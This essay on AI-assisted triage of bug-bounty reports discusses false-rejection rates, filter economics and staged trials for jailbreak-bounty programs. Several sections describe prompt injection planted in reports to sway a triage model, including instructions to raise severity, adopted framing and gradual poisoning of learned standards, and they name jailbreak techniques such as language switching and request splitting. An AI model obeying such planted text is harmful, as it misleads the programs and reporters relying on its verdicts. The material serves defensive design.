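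Matching human accuracy is a reasonable condition for automating a task, but HackerOne hasn't published how often the analysts or the agents wrongly close a real finding. If 1% of the reports the agents closed were real findings, about 50 findings would be lost for every 10,000 submissions.

HackerOne (2026) promises "human accountability for consequential decisions". An automatic closure can be consequential for the reporter, who loses five reputation points if the verdict is "not applicable". However, HackerOne sends a report back to a person if the reporter comments on the closure, and programs can reopen any closed report.

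HackenProof has claimed that it handles 70% of about 6,100 monthly submissions (about 4,300) without a person, and it is aiming for 85% (about 5,200). But HackenProof's *Managed Vulnerability Triage Services* offers customers a choice of manual, AI or hybrid triage, and recommends the hybrid, in which analysts confirm every decision. The 70% therefore probably describes the automated service or only the early steps of triage, and a report counted as handled may not always have been closed.

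None of these four organizations appears to have published a false-rejection rate.

### A study that did measure false rejections

In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict which reports human reviewers had accepted. They collected 9,942 publicly disclosed HackerOne reports, 8,542 valid and 1,400 invalid. They trained RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model than GPT-5 or DeepSeek, on four-fifths of the reports and tested all three on the rest. GPT-5 and DeepSeek received the text of each test report and were asked for a one-word verdict.

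The last two rows of the table cover only reports of information disclosure, meaning flaws that reveal data they shouldn't.

| Filter | Overall accuracy | Valid reports wrongly rejected | Invalid reports caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept everything | 85.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 82.2% | 8.8% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek | 78.9% | 15.4% | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa, trained on past reports | 88.1% | 4.4% | 42.5% |
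| GPT-5, information disclosure | 78.1% | 12.8% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5 with similar past reports, information disclosure | 88.5% | 10.9% | 85.6% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek were less accurate than a filter that accepts every report. Many of their errors involved plausible but out-of-scope reports, or reports whose evidence was mostly in screenshots or videos.

GPT-5 caught almost three times as many invalid reports, and rejected slightly fewer valid ones, when the researchers showed it up to three similar past reports with the reason for each rejection. Giving it only the program's list of covered sites made it perform worse, and it wrongly rejected 23% of valid reports. This supports Elastic's and Splunk's view that a model needs to know how a team has judged similar reports.

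The results are weak evidence of how well current systems work. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and in this test it could neither inspect the code nor run an attack. Also, 86% of the disclosed reports were valid, while most reports in an ordinary queue are not.

The human verdicts may not be reliable either. The researchers found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes, and in 60% of them the reporter with the higher reputation got the better result. The reverse happened in 25%. Experienced reporters may have provided better evidence, but if reviewers were more lenient toward them, a model trained on those verdicts would learn the same leniency.

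### Why detecting AI authorship doesn't help

A filter that rejected reports for being machine-written would be using the wrong criterion. *Triaging the AI Horde* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026) is by an open-source triager who receives 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all of them now AI-written.

Suppose 95% of valid reports and 95% of invalid ones are machine-written, and a program uses a perfect AI detector to reject all machine-written reports. Out of 1,000 reports, 50 of them valid, it would reject 950, including 47 or 48 of the valid ones. Two or three of the remaining 50 would be valid, so the validity rate would still be about 5%.

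Many existing detectors look for predictable text, but people also write vulnerability reports from templates, so Ding and colleagues warn that detectors will wrongly flag honest researchers. They also explain that watermarks, which hide a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, work poorly in this field. Code often allows only one correct word in a given place, and forcing a different one can break the code.

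### What a good filter does to the queue

Suppose a filter rejects 90% of bad reports and 4% of good ones. Its effect depends on how many of the reports are valid.

| For every 1,000 reports | 5% valid | 25% valid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real findings received | 50 | 250 |
| Bad reports rejected | 855 | 675 |
| Real findings rejected | 2 | 10 |
| Reports left for people | 143 | 315 |
| Validity rate of those reports | 34% | 76% |
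| Overall accuracy of the filter | 90.3% | 91.5% |

The filter greatly improves both queues. But in the queue where 25% of reports are valid, it loses five times as many findings, even though its overall accuracy is slightly higher. If a program's reports improve, as curl's did in 2026, the program will lose more findings to the same filter and won't notice if it tracks only accuracy.

The best GPT-5 setup in the study would do worse than this hypothetical filter. If its results carried over to a queue in which 5% of reports were valid, it would leave about 181 reports, a quarter of them valid, and wrongly reject five or six of the 50 valid ones.

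Filtering reports twice loses more real findings than filtering them once. If HackerOne's screening and a customer's own agent each rejected 4% of the real findings that reached them, the customer would lose nearly 8% in total.

### Checking a sample of the rejections

A program can have people triage a random sample of the rejected reports to estimate how many real findings the filter has rejected. If the filter rejects *R* reports and reviewers identify *x* real findings in a sample of *n*, the estimate is *R* × *x*/*n*. The reviewers shouldn't know the filter's reasons, because those could influence their verdicts.

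Real findings are rare among the rejections, so a small sample can be falsely reassuring. In the 5% example, the filter rejects 857 reports, two of them real findings. A sample of 100 has only a 22% chance of including at least one of the two. If reviewers find no real findings in the sample, they can say with 95% confidence only that the filter lost no more than about 23, a third of all the real ones.

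A program can combine samples from several months, as long as the filter hasn't changed. It can also sample more heavily where mistakes are likely. For example, reviewers might check half of the 100 rejections the model was least sure about and one in 20 of the other 757, for a total of about 88 reports. To estimate how many findings were lost overall, they would count each finding from the first group as two and each from the second as 20.

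An easier test is to run the filter on findings the program has already confirmed, with the duplicate search turned off. If it rejects 4 of 100, its false-rejection rate is probably between 1% and 10%. This test takes little reviewer time, but it may miss errors the filter makes on new kinds of flaw.

The program should also break the results down by type of flaw. Elastic's agent was too skeptical of cross-site scripting, a common class of website flaw. This problem didn't show up in Elastic's sample of 300 reports and appeared only when Elastic ran the agent on its full history.

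### Reports written for the triage model

Anyone who submits a report can include text meant to sway the model that reads it, such as an instruction to raise the severity. Subtler framing works too. In more than 30% of analyses, early versions of Elastic's agent adopted the reporter's language without checking it.

Elastic's main defense is to limit what a misled agent can do. The agent has no password for HackerOne and can't post anything publicly. Separate software puts the agent's conclusions in an internal comment, and a person decides what to do with them. HackenProof gives AI assistants more power through a tool that connects them to its dashboard. Horlan writes in *AI-Powered Bug Bounty Triage* that an assistant can use an employee's login to change a report's status, set its severity and post comments. If a report misled such an assistant, the mistake could take effect before anyone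 noticed.

Learning from past verdicts creates another risk, because someone could send a series of reports designed to gradually change the model's standards. Elastic's agent doesn't currently learn from its results, which protects it from this risk, but Elastic plans to add that ability. Splunk's rule that a person must review each lesson before adding it to the skill would reduce the risk.

HackenProof publishes its triage instructions, so careful reporters can check their work before submitting. A careless sender can use the same instructions to rewrite a false report until a model accepts it. The program therefore needs at least one check that rewriting can't affect, such as running the proof of concept.

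### When the finder and the checker share a blind spot

Reporters and triagers may use the same model, which could then repeat its own mistake when it checks the report. Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false reports. Requiring approval from a second, equally accurate checker with unrelated errors would reduce that to 1%. If both checkers made exactly the same errors, the figure would stay at 10%.

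Cloudflare recommends using different models to discover and validate flaws. Splunk has two AI reviewers check code separately, using different models when it can and otherwise running the same model twice. Running the same model twice can catch random errors but not errors the model makes consistently.

Different tools can also share a blind spot. Ding and colleagues describe how someone could write a false report about a kind of memory error that neither code analysis nor automated testing can easily rule out. The report might pass every step because no tool could disprove it. A pipeline should label such a claim "unverified" and limit the computing time used to check it.

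### Appeals that cost nothing to write

Under HackerOne's rules, a comment on a closed report sends it back to a person, which gives honest reporters a simple remedy. But a script can comment on every closure, and if HackerOne had to honor all those comments, it would have to do the work it had saved. A program could give each reporter a few unconditional appeals and ask for new evidence, such as a recording of the attack, for any further ones.

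Counting appeals also underestimates the number of mistakes. If a filter rejects ten real findings and only half of the reporters object, the program learns of five at most. Newcomers may be especially likely to assume that the verdict was right, so a program still needs to audit rejected reports that nobody appeals.

### Grouping jailbreaks by method

AI companies appear to have published little about how they group jailbreak reports. Zheng and colleagues compared the wording of reports to find similar ones. Software that did this with jailbreak reports would often match them because the jailbreaks ask the same forbidden question, not because they use the same method.

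A program could remove the forbidden question from each jailbreak and have a model describe the technique that remains, such as switching to another language or splitting a request into harmless-looking parts. It could then group the jailbreaks by those descriptions and test the groups by running the jailbreaks on several versions of the company's safeguards. Jailbreaks that work on exactly the same versions probably exploit the same weakness. This test is the closest a program can easily get to checking Splunk's requirement that duplicates share a root cause.

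Suppose 1,000 working variants fall into four groups of 250, and a person reads five from each. At 20 minutes per report, the reading takes under seven hours, instead of 333 hours for all 1,000. But if ten of the variants in one group exploit a fifth weakness, five random picks from that group have only a 19% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer should pick some of the least typical members of each group as well. The program should also reopen and pay for any "duplicate" that still works after the company has fixed the original.

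Grouping also helps with safety because it doesn't require the dangerous answers. The company could store those separately and show them only to the specialist who judges whether they are correct. Google Cloud recommends that organizations scanning for software flaws get their AI provider to agree not to retain any data. A company running a biology bounty has even more reason to insist on this, or to run the triage model on its own computers.

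Jailbreak reports are also unusually hard to give to a model safely. A bug bounty for ordinary software might treat text that tries to override a model's instructions as a sign of abuse, but nearly every valid jailbreak report contains such text. The triage model should therefore have no power to pay rewards or close reports, however convincing its verdict.

A model with ordinary safeguards may refuse to read a report. Google Cloud notes that many AI providers block or throttle automated security testing by default. OpenAI has limited GPT-6 Astra to reviewing and patching code and blocks requests for working exploits (The Hacker News, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests*, 2026). Anthropic has expanded access to Claude with reduced safeguards for vetted security teams (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026).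 An AI company could make a similar exception for its own triage staff.

Some refusals will remain, as they did when Anthropic graded its February 2025 challenge. When a model refuses to assess a report, the pipeline must record the report as unread and send it to a person. If it counts refusals as rejections, it will tend to discard the reports with the most dangerous content.

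## Weighing saved triage against missed findings

Every filter saves reviewers some time and loses some real findings, so a program has to decide how many lost findings the saved time is worth. Oyama and colleagues quantify this tradeoff for software bounties in their model of researchers racing attackers.

### A race between researchers and attackers

The starting point is a model in *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024). A software vendor announces a bounty and releases a product that may contain a severe flaw. Expert researchers and attackers then decide how hard to search for it. If a researcher finds it first, the vendor pays the bounty and fixes the flaw. If an attacker does, the vendor suffers a breach. A larger bounty makes researchers search harder, so they find the flaw first more often.

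This model counts only successful discoveries, so bad reports cost the vendor nothing. Oyama and colleagues added a triage cost for the vendor and a participation cost for researchers. The participation cost, which attackers avoid, can represent a deposit, an identity check, a cap or the work of building a proof of concept.

A researcher takes part if the expected reward, minus the cost of searching, at least covers the participation cost *f*. Each new researcher lowers everyone else's chance of being first, so researchers keep joining until the two are equal:

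K·Pₑ·(B + r) − w·e²/2 = f

Here K is the chance that the product contains a severe flaw, Pₑ is one researcher's chance of finding it first, B is the bounty, and r is the value of the reputation gained. The researcher's effort is e, and w sets its cost. If f rises, some researchers leave until the rewards for the rest cover f.

The vendor's expected cost has three terms:

C = K·m·Pₐ·L + K·n·Pₑ·B + β·n·e

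The first term is breach damage, where m is the number of attackers, Pₐ is each one's chance of being first, and L is the loss from a breach. The second is the bounty bill for n researchers. The third is the cost of triage, where n·e is the researchers' total effort and β is the cost of processing the reports that one unit of effort produces, assuming the number of reports rises in proportion to total effort.

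### What a higher participation cost does

In the base case there are 10 attackers, a breach costs 30 and the bounty is 20.46, with both amounts in the model's units. Oyama and colleagues raise the participation cost from 0.1285 to 0.175. They chose these values so that the pool of experts would shrink by about two-thirds. The damage and bounty figures in this table follow from their equations.

| | Lower participation cost | Higher participation cost |
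| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert researchers | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Effort per researcher | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Total effort | 9.25 | 3.68 |
| Expected breach damage | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| Expected bounty payments | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Vendor's cost before triage | 13.1 | 14.3 |

The vendor pays fewer bounties but loses more to breaches, so its cost before triage rises by 1.18. Total effort falls by 5.57 units, and each unit of reduction saves β in triage. The rule therefore lowers the vendor's total cost only if β is above 1.18/5.57, or about 0.211.

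The vendor's loss from the rule grows with the cost of a breach. With no triage burden, the loss is 0.51 when a breach costs 10, 1.18 when it costs 30, and 11.01 when it costs 100. The last figure is so large partly because the higher participation cost drives away every researcher in that case.

These results assume that the vendor leaves its bounty unchanged. In the base case, a vendor that can change its bounty gains nothing from the rule, because it could already reduce the number of researchers by offering less. For example, when β is 0.20, the vendor raises its bounty from 17.34 to 19.67 to win back some researchers, but its total cost still rises from 14.56 to 14.99.

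With fewer rivals, each remaining researcher still succeeds more often, which can hide the loss from a platform.

### Junk, backlogs and invented parameters

The modeled reports include no junk, although junk is the reason programs adopt these rules. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) separates the cost of generating possible findings from the costs of validating and triaging them, and notes that lower generation costs can raise the other two without producing more real findings. Junk is easy to add to the model. If checking junk costs the vendor J and the rule deters a share x of it, the base-case rule pays when 5.57β + xJ is more than 1.18. Even if β were zero, the rule would pay if it saved junk review worth 9% of the vendor's other costs.

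The model also assumes that the vendor processes every report. A program that receives 1,000 reports and has time to read only 500, chosen at random, misses about half of its real findings. A filter that wrongly rejected 10% of the real findings but left no more than 500 reports to read would reduce the loss from about half to a tenth.

The parameters are illustrative. In the base case, attackers win more than half of the races even before the rule, while the measured share of disclosed vulnerabilities that attackers exploit is a few percent. When Oyama and colleagues lowered the attackers' gains so that attackers won between 5% and 50% of races, the threshold for β fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. A threshold existed in all 14 sets of parameters in their main robustness check, but the design guarantees one wherever the rule does harm at zero triage burden, because triage savings grow with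 β and breach damage doesn't.

The effect of a smaller pool also depends on the formula for who wins the race. In the main version of their model, Gal-Or and colleagues find that a private program should invite fewer researchers than there are attackers, because each extra rival weakens the others' incentive to search. With 10 attackers, the best number is about five. This doesn't directly contradict the result about participation costs, because an invitation limit doesn't add to the invited researchers' costs. But it shows that a smaller pool isn't always worse.

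Attackers and researchers may also look for different flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite a RAND study in which the chance that two parties had found the same flaw was under 1% over 90 days and about 40% over 14 years. They also cite Atefi and colleagues, who found that the flaws attackers exploited in Chromium and Firefox differed systematically from those bounty hunters reported. A lost report helps attackers less when the two groups' findings overlap less.

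The vendor's own staff may also make up for some lost reports. *Incentivizing Crowds and Intergroup Spillovers* (Zhou, Hui and Kwon, 2026) studied Python after the Internet Bug Bounty began paying outsiders to report its vulnerabilities in 2013. Python's maintainers then reported fewer bugs than before, relative to Java's, probably in part because bugs had become harder to find. If outsiders left, maintainers might find more bugs again, although the study didn't observe that.

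The 0.211 threshold therefore can't guide a real program. The coverage loss is more believable because it only requires that a rule deters some capable researchers and that attackers sometimes find the flaws those researchers would have reported. The warning about success rates also holds.

### What programs gained by opening up

*Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) provides some direct evidence of what programs miss when they gate submissions. It studied 86 Bugcrowd programs that went from invitation-only to public, using data from 2012 to mid-2021. Compared with programs that stayed private, each gained on average about 23 submissions a week, including six new vulnerabilities and seven duplicates. Much of the increase faded within three or four weeks, but the programs still did better than they had when private.

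At 20 minutes per report, the extra submissions would take under eight hours a week to check, or about 77 minutes per new vulnerability. That would be worthwhile for most companies. But the data predate the surge in machine-generated reports. If opening a program today also brought in 100 junk reports a week, checking would take 41 hours a week, or almost seven hours for each of the same six vulnerabilities. The companies also chose when to open their programs, so the gain might be smaller for a company picked at random.

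### A test using the program's own records

Oyama and colleagues derive a test that a program can apply after it adds a filter. The filter changes the program's cost in two ways. It saves triage time and bounty payments, and it lets attackers reach some flaws first. Attackers can't gain more flaws than researchers have stopped reporting, so the filter must have helped if:

savings > harm per missed finding × drop in valid severe reports

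The test can show that the filter helped, but not that it didn't. If the savings are smaller, the filter may still have helped, because attackers may never find some of the missed flaws.

Suppose an open jailbreak program receives 1,000 reports a month, and each costs $100 to review. Four of them describe severe jailbreaks, which earn bounties of $10,000 each. After the company introduces a $100 deposit, it receives 400 reports, three of them severe. It saves $60,000 on reviews and $10,000 on bounties, so the deposit has helped if an attacker using the missed jailbreak would cause less than $70,000 of harm.

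That may be true of a jailbreak for writing spam. If the harm would be $1 million, the test can't show whether the deposit is worthwhile. It still would be if fewer than 7% of the missed jailbreaks reached an attacker who used them. The harm should include damage to the public, which may be far larger than the company's own losses.

A single month is also too short to judge a filter. If the true average is four severe reports a month, the company will receive three or fewer in 43% of months, even with no filter.

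### When the possible harm is catastrophic

For a biology jailbreak, the harm term can be thousands of times larger than the savings, because only the savings are capped by what the program spends, which is $140,000 a month in this example.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates misuse risk by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. A missed jailbreak raises the chance of success until the company fixes it. Suppose people make 10 attempts a year, the jailbreak adds 1 in 10,000 to each attempt's chance of success, and a success causes $10 billion in damage. If a filter delays the fix by three months, the delay adds $2.5 million in expected harm.

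Each of the first three inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If all three are too high by that much, the expected harm is $2,500, and if all are too low, it is $2.5 billion. The deposit's $70,000 savings fall within that range, so whether the deposit is worthwhile depends on numbers nobody can measure well. Attackers plan in secret, and there is no record of how likely or costly a catastrophe would be if it has never happened. Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they warn that very cautious estimates could raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

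Delay may be easier to reason about than dollars. In one of their simulations, risk passed the acceptable level three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. They assume the company can respond within a month of noticing the problem, which leaves about two months to notice it. A filter that delayed a report by ten weeks would use all of that time.

A company can avoid much of the guesswork by setting its review budget first, then choosing the filters that miss the fewest severe jailbreaks within that budget. It then only has to compare how many findings each option would miss, and it can include those missed because reports went unread.

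### Combining filters

Suppose that, of the invented program's 1,000 monthly reports, 600 describe jailbreaks that don't work, 300 are variants of others, and 100 describe distinct working jailbreaks, including the four severe ones. A short replay test, at 50 cents per report, removes the 600 that don't work. The other 400 get a full test at $25 each. Software then groups the variants, and people read 40 of them along with the 100 distinct jailbreaks. The total is about $24,000 a month, compared with $100,000 if people read every report.

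The table compares this combination with four others.

| Combination | What it stops | Cost to an honest newcomer | Cost to the program | How to measure false rejections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replay test and grouping | Jailbreaks that don't work, and most variants | Time to prepare a jailbreak that others can run | About $24,000 a month, including reading | Specialists recheck a sample of failed and grouped reports |
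| Replay, grouping, identity check and a cap of three open reports | Also bulk senders and banned users | Loss of anonymity, and a wait to send a fourth report | Identity checks and appeals | Exempt a random group from the cap and check |
| Replay, grouping and a $100 deposit | Also people who doubt their own reports | $100 at risk | Payment handling and disputes | Waive the deposit for a random group |
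| AI triage that can close reports, with appeals | Out-of-scope and trivial reports | Risk of a wrong closure, and time to appeal | A few dollars per report, plus audits | People review a random sample of closures without seeing the AI's verdict |
| Vetted entry and replay test | Most careless and bulk reports | An application, a wait and a possible refusal | Staff time for vetting | Let a random sample of refused applicants attack a test system |

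The program should start with replay and grouping, which burden honest reporters little. With both in place, a deposit would save much less. If it still cut every kind of cost by the same 60%, it would save about $15,000 a month in reading and computing, plus the $10,000 bounty on the severe jailbreak report it deterred. The deposit would then pass the one-sided test only if the harm from that unreported jailbreak was below $25,000, instead of $70,000.

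The losses from each measure also add up. If a deposit deterred a quarter of the people with real findings, and replay and grouping each wrongly rejected 5% of the real findings that reached them, the program would lose about a third of all real findings.

Another model, in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* (Zhou and Hui, 2026), gives some support for cutting the cost of handling reports before turning to penalties. It covers invalid reports that hackers submit without checking them. A penalty makes hackers spend more time checking and less time searching, which can leave the company worse off if it is bad at finding flaws itself and invalid reports are few or cheap to handle. Handling invalid reports more efficiently helps as long as the technology isn't too expensive. However, the model excludes deliberate spam, so it doesn't show that penalties are a mistake against people who send junk in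 bulk.

### A staged trial

The invented program could test its filters in three stages. In the first, the company runs replay and AI triage on every report, but people still read everything and the filters' results have no effect. The company then counts how many real findings the filters would have rejected. Two people should judge each report independently, because Zheng and colleagues found that human reviewers sometimes reach different verdicts on very similar reports.

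The second stage tests deposits, caps and identity checks, which can deter people before they submit anything. The company randomly assigns half of its registered reporters to pay the deposit and waives it for the rest, then compares the number of working jailbreaks from each group. If both groups report the same jailbreak, it should count for both, because crediting only the first report would overstate what the faster group added. The company needs to check account holders' identities during this stage, or people could open new accounts until they got a waiver.

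The smaller the loss the company wants to detect, the more reports it needs. The first row of the table shows how many findings the filter must pass without a mistake for the company to be 95% confident that the filter rejects fewer than 5% of findings. The other rows show how many reports the company needs for an 80% chance of detecting the stated drop at the 5% significance level.

| What the company wants to know | Findings needed | Time, counting all 100 working jailbreaks a month | Time, counting only the four severe ones |
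| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the filter wrongly reject fewer than 5%? | 59 | 18 days | 15 months |
| Does the deposit halve the number of findings? | 49 without the deposit, 25 with it | 1 month | 2 years |
| Does the deposit cut findings by a quarter? | 221 without the deposit, 166 with it | 4 to 5 months | 9 years |

If one report in ten contains a working jailbreak, the first test needs about 590 reports. Detecting a halving in the number of working jailbreaks takes about 490 reports from the group without the deposit, and detecting a drop of a quarter takes about 2,200. These are minimums, because a few people may supply many of the findings. Zrahia and colleagues found that the top 100 researchers in the Bugcrowd data earned 44% of the rewards. If one such person lands in the group without the deposit, the deposit will look more harmful than it is. The company can reduce this problem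 by pairing reporters with similar records and assigning one of each pair to each group.

Severe jailbreaks are too rare for the trial to rely on. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports many universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. A trial on a well-defended model might therefore receive no severe reports from either group. If it receives only one or two, a single verdict can change the result. In one Anthropic bounty, a report that first looked like a universal jailbreak turned out to depend on a flaw in how the company had deployed the system.

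For the first stage, the company can ask testers to submit 59 severe jailbreaks that it already knows about and that still work on a frozen copy of a model. The reviewers and the filter shouldn't know which reports these are. The company can't use these reports to learn whom a deposit deters, because the testers aren't risking their own money. For the second stage, the company could count partial jailbreaks, such as those that answer at least three of ten forbidden questions. It would have to assume that a deposit deters people with partial jailbreaks about as much as people with severe ones.

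Waiting for actual attacks would take even longer. Oyama and colleagues calculate that a program in their base case could detect the drop in reports from as few as 13 recorded events, but would need at least 112 to detect the rise in breaches.

In the third stage, the company applies the filter to most reporters but exempts a random 10%, so it can see whether the filter's effects shift as models and reporters change. It also keeps a free channel open for urgent reports. It should decide in advance what would make it suspend the filter, such as the rejection of a planted severe jailbreak or a public leak by someone whose report the filter had turned away.
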